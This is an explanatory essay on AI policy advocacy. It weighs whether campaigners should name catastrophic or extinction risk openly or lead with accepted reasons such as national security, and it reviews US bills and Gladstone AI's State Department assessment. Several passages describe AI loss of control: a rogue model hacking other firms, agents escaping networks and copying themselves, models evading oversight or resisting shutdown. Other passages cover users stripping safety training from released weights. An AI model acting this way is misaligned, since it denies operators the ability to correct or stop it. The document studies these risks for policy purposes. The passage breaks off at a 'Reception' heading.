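# Stating Catastrophic Risk Openly or Leading with Accepted Reasons in AI Policy

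## What are the two strategies?

Some advocates of AI regulation want it because they think AI could cause a catastrophe. Many policymakers doubt that, or do not know what to do about it. But they readily accept that governments should deal with foreign hackers, terrorist weapons, lost jobs and harm to children. So these advocates have to choose which reasons to give, and which to give first.

Dual-rationale advocacy means arguing for a policy on the grounds of both security or misuse and the risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) did this in *Defense in Depth*, their company Gladstone AI's assessment for the US State Department. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) did too, in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders that consumer, family-policy and AI safety organisations also signed. The signatories wrote that the most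 advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and they also appealed to national security and complained of products that endanger users.

The other strategy is to lead with an accepted frame, meaning a reason for a policy that the audience already treats as legitimate, such as national security, jobs or child safety. A lobbyist who is very worried about runaway AI but talks to a committee only about Chinese hackers is using this strategy. A lobbyist who worries only about Chinese hackers is using it too, and a listener usually cannot tell the two apart.

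People often confuse dual-rationale advocacy with extinction-first advocacy, which argues for a policy mainly on the ground that advanced AI could kill everyone. Both state the catastrophic risk openly. If every sentence about catastrophe were removed, an extinction-first argument would have little or nothing left, while a dual-rationale argument would still give reasons for the policy. A senator who thinks human extinction is a fantasy can therefore accept the dual-rationale argument and vote for the bill because of the weapons.

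These labels describe arguments, and the same people may use more than one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is best known for warning that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Yet its policy site post *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomed a Senate bill on weaponization and loss of control as a step toward preventing existential risk.

### Misuse, loss of control and catastrophe

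Misuse is people using AI to do harm. Suppose a former laboratory technician with a grudge is trying to grow a dangerous virus. After each failed attempt, the technician asks a chatbot for help, and it finds the mistake. The system is working as designed, and the problem is the person giving the instructions.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. For example, a company might give an AI agent a programming task inside a closed network. Without being told to, the agent might escape the network, break into another firm's servers to get what it needs, and copy itself to machines the company cannot reach. Part of this scenario has already happened. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a hack by a rogue OpenAI model in July 2026 and on a House bill to let the government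 shut down or restrict risky models.

The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, separates these dangers. It has one category for malicious use and another for malfunctions, which include loss of control, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists conditions for loss of control from the same review, including an ability to evade oversight and to carry out long-term plans. The separation matters in practice because the remedies differ. A developer can reduce misuse by screening customers and training the model to refuse certain requests, but neither step does much to stop a model from departing from the instructions of trusted staff.

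Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large-scale damage, up to human extinction. Misuse would cause a catastrophe if the technician's virus escaped through a few airports and killed tens of millions of people, and loss of control would cause one if runaway agents shut down power and water across a continent. Most misuse, and every loss of control so far, has been far less severe.

Lawmakers use a far lower threshold for catastrophic risk than advocates usually do. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of the most advanced models, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving weapons help that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack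 or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A member of Congress can support a bill on catastrophic risk in this sense without having any view on extinction.

### One rule, argued for in different ways

Suppose a rule requires the government to test advanced AI models before companies release them. An advocate could defend this rule by citing weapons misuse alone, misuse and loss of control together, or extinction alone. The statute's wording might be the same in each case, but officials would apply it differently.

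If the argument rests only on weapons misuse, testers need to find out what a malicious person could do only with the model's help. They might give novices a task that stands in for part of building a weapon, let half of them use the model, and compare the results. The natural testers are agencies that already know about weapons and can keep secrets. The nearest real counterpart to such testing is the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It covers only cyber capabilities, and participation is voluntary. Agencies develop classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive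 the model. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

A rule with this security rationale has achieved its purpose when officials know what the model offers an attacker and defenders have had time to prepare. That endpoint is fairly clear, though the public may have to trust officials that it has been reached. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside body to catch errors. A security rationale easily leads to this kind of secrecy, which is one reason critics worry about securitisation, or presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified.

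Adding loss of control to the argument adds a different kind of test. Knowing that a model can break into a network does not tell the tester whether it would do so unprompted, or whether it would hide the fact afterwards. The tester has to study what the model tends to do, including when it has no reason to think anyone is watching. The setting matters too. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), as its title is usually cut, is a study of

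 how operators could lose control of AI systems and how they could prepare for it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* concentrates on deployment context, meaning a system's intended use and the environment it runs in, because researchers still understand too little about the part that a model's own capabilities and propensities play. On that view a test of the model alone, away from the passwords and permissions it will have at work, could miss much of the danger.

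The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is a real bill of this type. In the U.S. Congress text, the definition of an adverse AI incident includes a "loss-of-control scenario", weaponization by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, and threats to infrastructure, civil liberties and labour markets. MacKenzie explains in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that developers would have to submit systems for testing before deployment or face penalties, and the Department of Energy would gather data to guide later regulation. The FRONTIER Act would give the work to the Department of Commerce instead. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new under secretary would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers on an ongoing basis, and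 companies would have to report risks from models that they use only internally. This last duty makes sense mainly if the model itself might misbehave, since malicious customers would have no access to such models.

It is much harder to tell when such a rule has worked. Testers can compare a model's help with weapons to what is already public, but there is no agreed measure for loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposed framework, says that metrics for loss of control and for recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) do not yet exist. A clean result today is also weak evidence of how the same model will behave next month with new tools and permissions.

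If extinction is the only argument, testing before release comes too late. A system capable of killing everyone might do so from inside the company that built it, so testers would have to start during training and look for signs that the system could escape, resist shutdown or improve itself. The standard for passing would also change. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, assessors ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of probability and magnitude. By that calculation, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born, so few products could pass. The rule would succeed only if it kept the dangerous system from ever existing, which would make it closer to a ban than to a testing rule.

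No prominent bill rests on extinction risk alone. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, comes closest. The Office of Sen. Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes a new agency that would monitor advanced systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. A milder bill addresses a narrower worry about self-improvement. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body within Commerce, to track how far AI systems research and develop their own successors.

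The stated reason for a policy does not fully determine how strict the policy is. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but one requires a licence before release, a revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. A narrow rationale can also produce a strong measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which goes well beyond anything in the voluntary order.

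### Sincerity and changing frames

Advocates can lead with an accepted reason honestly. AI-assisted cyberattacks do real damage, and many people who argue from them are sincere. Others value a narrow measure for what it makes possible later, and they can say so openly. Staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the June order partly because, although it focuses on cybersecurity, it begins to build institutions that will be needed as capabilities grow. Advocates are concealing something only when they hide their main reason from people who would want to know it.

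What an audience accepts also changes, sometimes quickly. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security after January 2025, when Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The June 2026 order fits that pattern. But by September, Senator Adam Schiff was writing in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) about an existential threat and about developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". In October, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that a White House task force had told AI companies to report rogue behaviour. Warnings about loss of control sounded eccentric to many officials in 2024, but by late 2026 the White House was acting on them. Whether a given speech leads with an accepted frame therefore depends on who is listening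 and when.

### Judging results

A strategy's success can be judged in four ways. Attention gained covers hearings, press coverage, statements by officials and bills that never pass. Measures adopted covers laws, orders and programmes that take effect. Policy fit is how far an adopted measure would reduce the risk that its advocates most want reduced. Durability is whether the measure survives a change of government.

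A strategy can succeed by one standard and fail by another. The June 2026 order was adopted, and it suits people who mainly fear cyberattacks. It poorly suits people who mainly fear loss of control, because a model qualifies for review by its hacking ability and its developer can decline to take part. Biden's order was also adopted, but it lasted less than fifteen months. Even so, the Congressional Research Service finds some similar tasks in the Trump order, so a policy idea may outlast the document that first contained it.

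Policy fit is the measure most open to dispute, because it depends on whose fear the policy is judged against. When advocates lead with an accepted reason but privately fear something else, their policy in effect has two scores, one for each.

It is even harder to credit any of these results to a choice of words, as the summer and autumn of 2026 show. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) places the White House's August testing framework weeks after rogue agents had breached companies, but Trump had ordered the framework in June, before the July hack. The senators who received the September letter had also read about the incidents it cited and heard from whistleblowers. Whitesides's office presents its bill as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. If Congress passes a strong law, it will be hard to tell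 how much the advocates' wording mattered.

There is also no comparison case, because nobody can rerun 2026 with the same hacks and whistleblowers but with letters that mention only China. Comparing different bills does not solve the problem, because advocates choose their arguments to suit the audience. If they use security arguments with officials who already want to act on security, those arguments will appear to succeed whatever their merits. And several groups usually lobby for the same measure at once, some talking about extinction and others about children, so even a lawmaker who changed her mind may not know which group persuaded her.

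Some facts are stronger evidence of influence than the order of events. A lawmaker may name the argument that persuaded her, or a bill may copy an advocate's definitions word for word. Researchers can also randomly assign people different messages, which addresses the problem of selection, but these experiments mostly measure opinions and seldom reach the people who write laws. The wording of a single document can settle little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal from 4 December 2026, cites cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the evasion of human control as reasons for testing, so if Congress adopted it, supporters of either strategy could claim credit.

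## Why do advocates disagree about which one works?

Advocates who fear the same catastrophe can still disagree about whether to mention it to a senator. Some object to silence on moral grounds, but advocates disagree mainly because they make different predictions about how the senator will react, what kind of law would follow, and whether she will take the next meeting. Hardly anyone has measured these things, so both sides rely largely on their own experience in meetings.

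### The case for openness

Officials cannot fix a problem that nobody has described to them. A minister who hears only that terrorists could use a chatbot to make a virus will probably choose remedies for misuse, which do little to prevent loss of control over AI.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, makes this argument in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He accepts that bioterrorism and job loss are real problems and that their remedies overlap a little with his own. But he has watched acquaintances promote the bioterrorism argument for years, and as far as he can tell it has produced nothing that would prevent superintelligence. That is a demanding test, and open warnings had not passed it either.

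An advocate of accepted frames can answer that the minister doesn't need to understand everything in the bill. Someone who knows about loss of control can draft the testing rule so that it covers runaway agents, and the sponsor can defend it as a security measure. This works best when the statute is very precise. If the statute leaves the choice of tests to an agency, staff who think the law is about terrorists will probably test whether a model helps terrorists.

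A rule also needs defenders after it passes. The head of the French think tank CeSIA argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that a recommendation is "brittle" if officials adopt it without its rationale, because nobody can defend it once it becomes inconvenient. The essay also describes meetings with ministers' staff after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown its hacking ability. The staff became more concerned about cyberattacks, but not about other risks. Because CeSIA does this kind of advocacy, the author tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

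Soares also thinks listeners notice when someone is arguing from a reason they consider secondary. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to name the extinction threat explicitly, but they did not. The legislature passed a weakened version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. A friend who had helped write the bill concluded that a slightly milder one might have survived. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, drew the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance were attacking AI regulation for helping China or big companies, so in his view they had never understood that anyone was talking about extinction. He also thought that asking for annual reports looked suspicious if the drafters really believed everyone might die.

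Soares admits that the episode fits both readings. In the comments, a critic asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, since the companies and investors lobbying against the existing one would have liked a stronger one even less. Soares replied that he remembered telling the drafters his version was less likely to pass. He thought it would do more good if it passed, and would improve the public conversation if it didn't. So the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to about how likely the stronger bill was to pass.

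His more direct evidence comes from private encounters. At a dinner in late 2024, he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official, and the boldest thing any of them said was that AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about self-improving AI wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares and Yudkowsky also asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their book. Five praised it strongly, one said they had no time, and one, the retired general Jack Shanahan, gave a qualified statement. He doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. This response was better than many advocates would have guessed. But praising a book commits a person to much less than voting for a law does, and most of the elected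 officials they approached declined to comment, though some praised the book privately.

The last argument for openness is that each person who speaks plainly makes it easier for the next. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) wanted to stop progress toward AI that matches humans in all areas, but people kept telling them that most AI safety experts disagreed. By their account, many of those experts privately wanted a halt too but publicly backed responsible scaling policies, under which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Every expert who held back therefore made those who spoke plainly look more extreme. Leahy and Alfour consider hiding a belief to be lying when it predictably misleads people.

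One commenter replied to Leahy and Alfour that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass, and that this is honest as long as she does not deny wanting $20. In the discussion on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, another commenter compared the issue with climate change. This commenter thought scientists helped by saying publicly that the danger was real, but that pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy did harm. An expert can follow that advice by being open about the risk of catastrophe without advocating a halt, and dual-rationale advocacy only requires openness about the risk.

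September 2026 looked much like what Leahy and Alfour had hoped for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, wrote that people were already starting to admit they thought AI might kill everyone, and that many more did so after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. In a preference cascade, people who had hidden an opinion because they thought few others shared it start to speak, which encourages more people to do the same. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported growing calls for regulation after two Anthropic researchers warned of extinction. Still, rogue AI agents had been in the news since July, and that alone could have made people more willing to speak. An insider who gives up a job also has a kind of credibility that an ordinary lobbyist lacks.

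### MIRI's communications strategy

MIRI based its communications strategy on these arguments. Its stated objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI, 2024). Legislators usually pass laws by trading concessions, and MIRI feared that this would weaken any law until it no longer protected anyone. It concluded that legislators would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understood that building such systems would kill everyone, including their own children. It wanted to reach policymakers and their staff, as well as the advisers they trust, especially those with national security experience. It also wanted to reach the public, because elected officials want to please voters.

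Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. It refused, partly because it thought audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, but mainly because it thought a mild message could not produce drastic action. It also observed that many other organisations were already building coalitions and making deals, which left the candid role unfilled. This last reason supports having some blunt groups, but it is weaker as a general defence of bluntness because it would no longer apply if every group took MIRI's advice.

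MIRI expected its approach to have short-term drawbacks. Officials might take its staff less seriously or stop inviting them, but MIRI accepted this in return for a reputation for straight talk. In the meantime, it also made a smaller request, asking governments and laboratories to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the controls on computing power and the procedures they would need to halt development later.

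This advocacy leads with extinction and offers no other reason to a listener who thinks extinction is absurd. By December 2025, MIRI (2025) was reporting more productive conversations with policymakers than a year earlier, and several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. MIRI added that it did not yet know how much of this would lead to action, and it was still hoping to hire someone to measure which arguments worked. It had not softened its message by mid-2026, when its *Announcing* (2026) listed an article in *The Hill* urging the US government to lead a global halt.

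### The case for accepted reasons

A lobbyist who sounds like a crank may discredit her proposal as well as herself, which advocates call poisoning the well. A long reply in the Alignment Forum discussion describes how this could happen. Enthusiastic newcomers get meetings with congressional staff, talk about AI risk and propose a licensing system, but they misjudge what Congress could pass and do not know who its factions are. The staff are polite and laugh about it afterwards. When an established think tank proposes something similar six months later, the staff already associate the idea with fools.

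The person who wrote that reply had interviewed people in policy jobs while evaluating grants and believed the effect was real. But they were "quite far from the action" and knew of only one case, secondhand, of someone losing standing by admitting to a fear of AI takeover. The newcomers in the story fail mostly because they do not understand Congress, and they might have failed just as badly with a proposal about bioweapons.

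Soares answers that advocates often make the danger sound like a fringe belief by acting embarrassed about it, even though Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have said there is a real problem. He also thinks advocates lose credibility by staying silent about it. An advocate who spends this year warning a congressman about bioweapons may exasperate him next year by saying that the real problem is that everyone will die. But the congressman may be more willing to listen by then, and the advocate will at least have gained access to him.

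*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes a joint submission to an international consultation that named no risks, not even cyberattacks. About ten civil society organisations wrote it, most of which had signed an earlier call for international limits on AI. They worried that an official who disagreed with any named risk would stop reading. CeSIA argued for naming the risks, hesitated for two weeks, and then sent its own submission. CeSIA's head still thinks being blunt can be a mistake in a first meeting, particularly if the official can adopt a useful recommendation without understanding catastrophic risk.

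Advocates of accepted frames also point out that bills need votes from people who disagree on many issues. A children's charity can support testing because chatbots have harmed teenagers, and a union can support it because it wants to know which jobs are at risk. Neither needs a view on superintelligence, and either might leave if the campaign became known for warning about the end of the world. But coalitions can sometimes tolerate more candour than their organisers expect. Consumer and family-policy groups signed the September 2026 letter to Senate leaders even though it mentioned existential risk. Soares sees no conflict here, because an advocate can tell a senator plainly what she believes, add that he need not agree, and work with him where their interests overlap.

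Advocates also disagree about the value of getting something now. The critic who argued with Soares about SB 1047 thought the bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, even though it fell far short of what was needed. A narrow law can also create an agency that later tests for loss of control.

Soares replies that people draw the wrong lesson from a weak bill. He thinks SB 1047 implied that annual safety reports could deal with the problem pretty well. He also doubts there is time to lead officials step by step from familiar dangers to superintelligence. But a shortage of time can support either side, because if a crisis comes in two years, a modest law already in force may be more useful than a strong one still in committee.

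Some advocates add that US officials see little difference between "this could cause a national security crisis" and "this could kill everyone", because either would be bad enough to act on. If so, mentioning extinction makes the warning harder to believe for no benefit. But even people who hold this view recognise that an official who hears "national security crisis" will probably picture a war with China, so someone still has to explain how an AI system could slip out of its operators' control. The argument therefore supports dropping the word "extinction", but not the subject of loss of control. The two phrases may also sound less alike to officials than these advocates think. According to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), Pentagon officials dismissed the September warnings as another round of panic about data centres while lawmakers were calling for rules.

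### Adapting to an audience while naming the risk

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor and a conservative, tried to combine the two approaches in a talk in Washington in September 2025. Miller (2025), in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, reports that the event had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many Trump administration staff. He told them that superintelligence would ruin five things they cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion.

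He put survival first and put his own estimate of the chance of doom at well over 50%. He then said that many people seem oddly unconcerned when he talks about extinction, and spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He compared AI systems in data centres to immigrants who would take jobs and never assimilate. He predicted that AI companions would put young people off marriage, and called superintelligence a false god. He ended by asking for a global shutdown of superintelligence development.

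Most of the reasons Miller chose support the policy he wanted. If superintelligence would end human work and replace human partners, that is about as direct a reason to stop it as extinction is. But his section on education shows how easily an accepted reason can support a different response. He complained that students were cheating with existing chatbots, and his own remedy had been to go back to exams on paper.

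Miller thought the talk went well, citing good questions and follow-up from conservative media, but he does not report that anyone changed a vote. A reader, Kaj Sotala, objected that the talk demonised everyone involved in building AI, along with much of the AI safety community, so people it convinced might ignore the researchers who know most about the problem. Miller answered that moral stigma is the main power campaigners have and that technical safety work often just makes AI companies look responsible. Sotala objected to Miller's choice of enemies, not to his appealing to conservatives or naming extinction, and speakers who never mention extinction can make the same mistake.

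### An illustrative model

Some of the disagreement is easier to see with numbers, all of them invented here. Suppose the value of arguing for a measure in a certain way is:

value = chance of adoption × policy fit × durability

Here policy fit is a share of the feared risk, and durability is a probability. Suppose an accepted frame has a 0.5 chance of getting a measure adopted, and the measure has a fit of 0.3 and a durability of 0.5. The value is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075. Openness might produce a measure with a fit of 0.7, because officials know what they are trying to prevent, and a durability of 0.6, because more of them can defend it. Its value would be 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 times its chance of adoption. Openness therefore does better if that chance exceeds 0.075 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.18, which is a little more than a third of the accepted frame's chance.

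The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the starting figures | Value of the accepted frame | Chance of adoption that openness must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 0.18 |
| Accepted frame's fit falls to 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.06 |
| Accepted frame's fit rises to 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.42 |
| Accepted frame's chance of adoption rises to 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.32 |
| Compromise cuts openness's fit to 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.31 |
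| Openness's durability falls to 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.36 |

Suppose advocates think openness has a 0.25 chance of adoption. On the starting figures, openness then scores higher than the accepted frame, 0.105 to 0.075. The change in any of the last four rows would reverse that. The biggest reversal comes from raising the accepted frame's fit to 0.7, which would happen if a skilled drafter could get the same tests into the law whatever reason the sponsor gave. Openness's durability could fall to 0.3 if one party came to see AI catastrophe as the other party's issue and repealed the law on taking office.

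The model treats the three inputs as independent, but stronger bills are usually harder to pass. It also cannot represent harm unless fit can be negative. For example, an advocate who talks only about beating China might help produce subsidies that speed up dangerous research. If that policy had a fit of −0.2 and the other starting figures stayed the same, its value would be −0.05, and greater durability would lower it further.

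The largest omission is what happens after the first attempt. An advocate who fails with openness can try again with an accepted frame. Suppose openness has only a 0.1 chance of success, which makes the first attempt worth 0.042. The second attempt must then contribute 0.033 to match the accepted frame's 0.075. Because the second attempt is needed only nine times in ten, it must have about a 0.24 chance of adoption, compared with 0.5 if the advocate had never mentioned catastrophe. Ignoring lost time, trying openness first is therefore worthwhile even at a 0.1 chance, unless failure cuts the accepted frame's chances by more than half. People who worry that talk of catastrophe will discredit later arguments are in effect predicting a cut that large. A success with an accepted frame also affects later bills, by giving advocates an agency to build on or by persuading Congress that it has already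 dealt with AI.

### Predictions that the record can test

If arguing from an accepted reason limits what a policy covers, we would expect measures won on security or child-safety grounds to contain little about loss of control, and agencies to add little later. If partial measures make it easier to address other risks later, we would expect some of those agencies to go on to study loss of control without a new disaster prompting them.

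If advocates have as little credibility to lose as the cautious side thinks, lawmakers should cancel meetings or refuse to sponsor bills when advocates mention extinction, and bills that mention loss of control should do worse than similar bills that don't. The campaign group ControlAI is an unusually clear test because it raises extinction with lawmakers directly. If Soares is right, many of the lawmakers it meets should be willing to repeat the concern in public.

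The timing of lawmakers' statements can help show what prompts them. The critic of Soares thought Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. If so, statements should cluster after new models and rogue incidents, regardless of what advocates were doing. If speaking plainly makes others more willing to speak, statements should also spread in months without such events, and fastest among lawmakers whom advocates have briefed or whose colleagues have already spoken.

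A change of government tests whether a measure lasts. If openness makes measures last, work on loss of control should survive best where officials cited that risk as the reason from the start. But a hostile new government might seek out that work and cut it first, while a programme with "security" in its name carried on.

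## What did the Gladstone assessment say, and what came of it?

Gladstone AI's assessment for the US State Department was an early attempt to argue from both dangers, and it was addressed to an office that dealt mainly with weapons. It received wide press coverage in March 2024. Congress has not enacted its central proposals, and it is hard to trace any American policy to it.

### A weapons office asks about AI

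Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who had founded an AI company, became seriously worried in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 convinced them that models would keep getting more capable as they got larger. They left the company and started briefing governments. Perrigo (2024), who broke the story of the assessment in TIME, reported that officials at many of the early briefings agreed the risks were significant but said they were another team's job. In late 2021 the brothers found more receptive officials in the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, where some teams handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

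In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the bureau invited bids for a study to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone, a four-person firm whose chief executive was then Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, won the $250,000 contract. In a description reproduced in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, the firm called the result the first assessment of risk from "weaponized and misaligned AI". A misaligned system is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. A nonproliferation office already treats dangerous technology as the government's business, so the risk of weaponized AI was an accepted reason for concern from the start.

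In VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, Jeremie Harris says that before ChatGPT, almost any policymaker would take AI safety researchers' warnings seriously if someone explained them clearly. He says the debate polarised afterwards, with technology companies lobbying for light regulation and some campaigners demanding a complete halt. His account suggests that loss of control was easier to discuss when fewer people had a stake in the answer. But he is relying on his memory of his own briefings, and Gladstone's business is briefing officials.

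The work took thirteen months. Gladstone consulted more than 200 people in the American, British and Canadian governments and at cloud companies, safety organisations and the leading AI laboratories. Jeremie Harris told GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that the firm also sought out sceptics and held workshops where weapons experts from across the US government looked for faults in its analysis and recommendations. Gladstone delivered the report on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March.

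### Two dangers with shared causes

Harris and colleagues said they aimed to counter "catastrophic national security risks from AI weaponization and loss of control". In a footnote, they included events that would lead to human extinction among "catastrophic risks". The executive summary's main text never mentions extinction, although the full document calls the worst case an extinction-level threat.

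The Gladstone assessment argued that the two dangers have the same causes. AI companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the assessment defined as AI that outperforms humans in every economically and strategically relevant area. The race gives companies a reason to neglect security, so a foreign government might steal a model and use it as a weapon. It also gives them a reason to neglect safety research, so a company might build something it cannot control. Each additional group that gets the technology could also misuse it or lose control of it. Officials who worried only about theft therefore had a reason to support some of the same measures as officials who worried about runaway AI.

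The assessment had stronger evidence for weaponization than for loss of control. For weaponization, it could draw on existing tools and consider what better ones would do. For loss of control, it relied mainly on theory. On that theory, a very capable system looks for effective ways to reach its goals, and for most goals it helps to gain power and avoid being switched off. A system with the wrong goals might therefore resist its operators even if nobody had designed it to. Krietzberg, who read the whole document, reported in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* that it admitted there was no direct empirical evidence that a future AGI would behave either dangerously or safely.

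### The plan

The Gladstone assessment sets out five "lines of effort". The first is for the executive branch within one to three years, and the fourth is for Congress over four years or more.

| Line of effort | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| 1. Interim safeguards | An "AI Observatory" to track advanced AI; mandatory safeguards for developers and a task force to oversee them; controls on the supply chain, including chip exports |
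| 2. Preparedness | Training for officials; a list of warning signs for AI incidents; contingency plans |
| 3. Research and standards | Federal money for safety research; safety and security standards for developers |
| 4. Domestic law | A licensing agency; civil and criminal liability; emergency powers |
| 5. International law | Treaty safeguards; an international agency to check compliance; supply-chain controls with allies |

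The assessment's most ambitious domestic proposal was a licensing agency called the Frontier AI Systems Administration. Developers would need its permission to train and release models above a certain amount of computing power. Training above a higher limit would be illegal. The agency could raise that limit once developers had shown that the best existing models were safe, or lower it if someone found dangerous abilities in them.

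To show how regulators might choose the limits, the authors used a "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train from scratch a system that equals the current best. Arms-control experts use "breakout" similarly, for the time a country would need to produce enough material for a nuclear bomb. The example regime aimed to make training an equivalent of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, take 18 months under worst-case assumptions.

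A rough calculation, much simpler than the authors' own, shows how a target like this becomes a limit on hardware. An outside estimate put GPT-4's training at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that chips perform. Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, so the required speed is:

(2.1 × 10²⁵) ÷ (4.7 × 10⁷) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

About 1,100 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do this while running at 40% of their rated speed. To keep the breakout timeline at 18 months, regulators would have to stop anyone from using a larger cluster without permission. If better algorithms then halved the computation needed, the same cluster would finish in nine months, and regulators would have to cut the limit to about 550 chips. The assessment recognised that such progress could eventually make limits on computing power impractical. It suggested that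 the agency could look into blocking publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient, but conceded that this might harm the US industry and prove unworkable.

The example limits in the full document were very low. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, found a first threshold at 10²³ FLOP, a second at 10²⁴, and a third at 10²⁵, above which models were considered too dangerous to develop for now. By the outside estimate, GPT-4 had already passed 10²⁵. Perrigo had described the example ceiling as just above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, so readers came away with different ideas about whether the plan would have outlawed models already on sale.

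One of the assessment's authors replied under Mowshowitz's post that all the numbers were illustrative rather than recommended, and that the field was moving so fast that any fixed threshold might soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said people would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway. He liked the plan's structure but thought a ban could not realistically start below 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the assessment's illustrative threshold.

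The two rationales supported different parts of this regime. In the example, the rules for models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP dealt largely with preventing theft and leaks, so anyone worried about weapons could support them. The ban above 10²⁵ was justified by the risk of loss of control. A sponsor who left out that risk could still have defended the security rules and perhaps the licences, but would have struggled to explain why a well-guarded American company should not train a larger model.

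According to Perrigo, the authors also wanted the government to "urgently" consider outlawing publication of the weights of powerful AI models, possibly with prison for offenders. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. The authors had seen how cheaply users with the weights could strip out a model's safety training. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that open source was generally wonderful and that they had spent a long time looking for an alternative. But a developer cannot take back published weights, and if a model turned out to be dangerous, he said, "all you can do is just take the damage".

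### Reception

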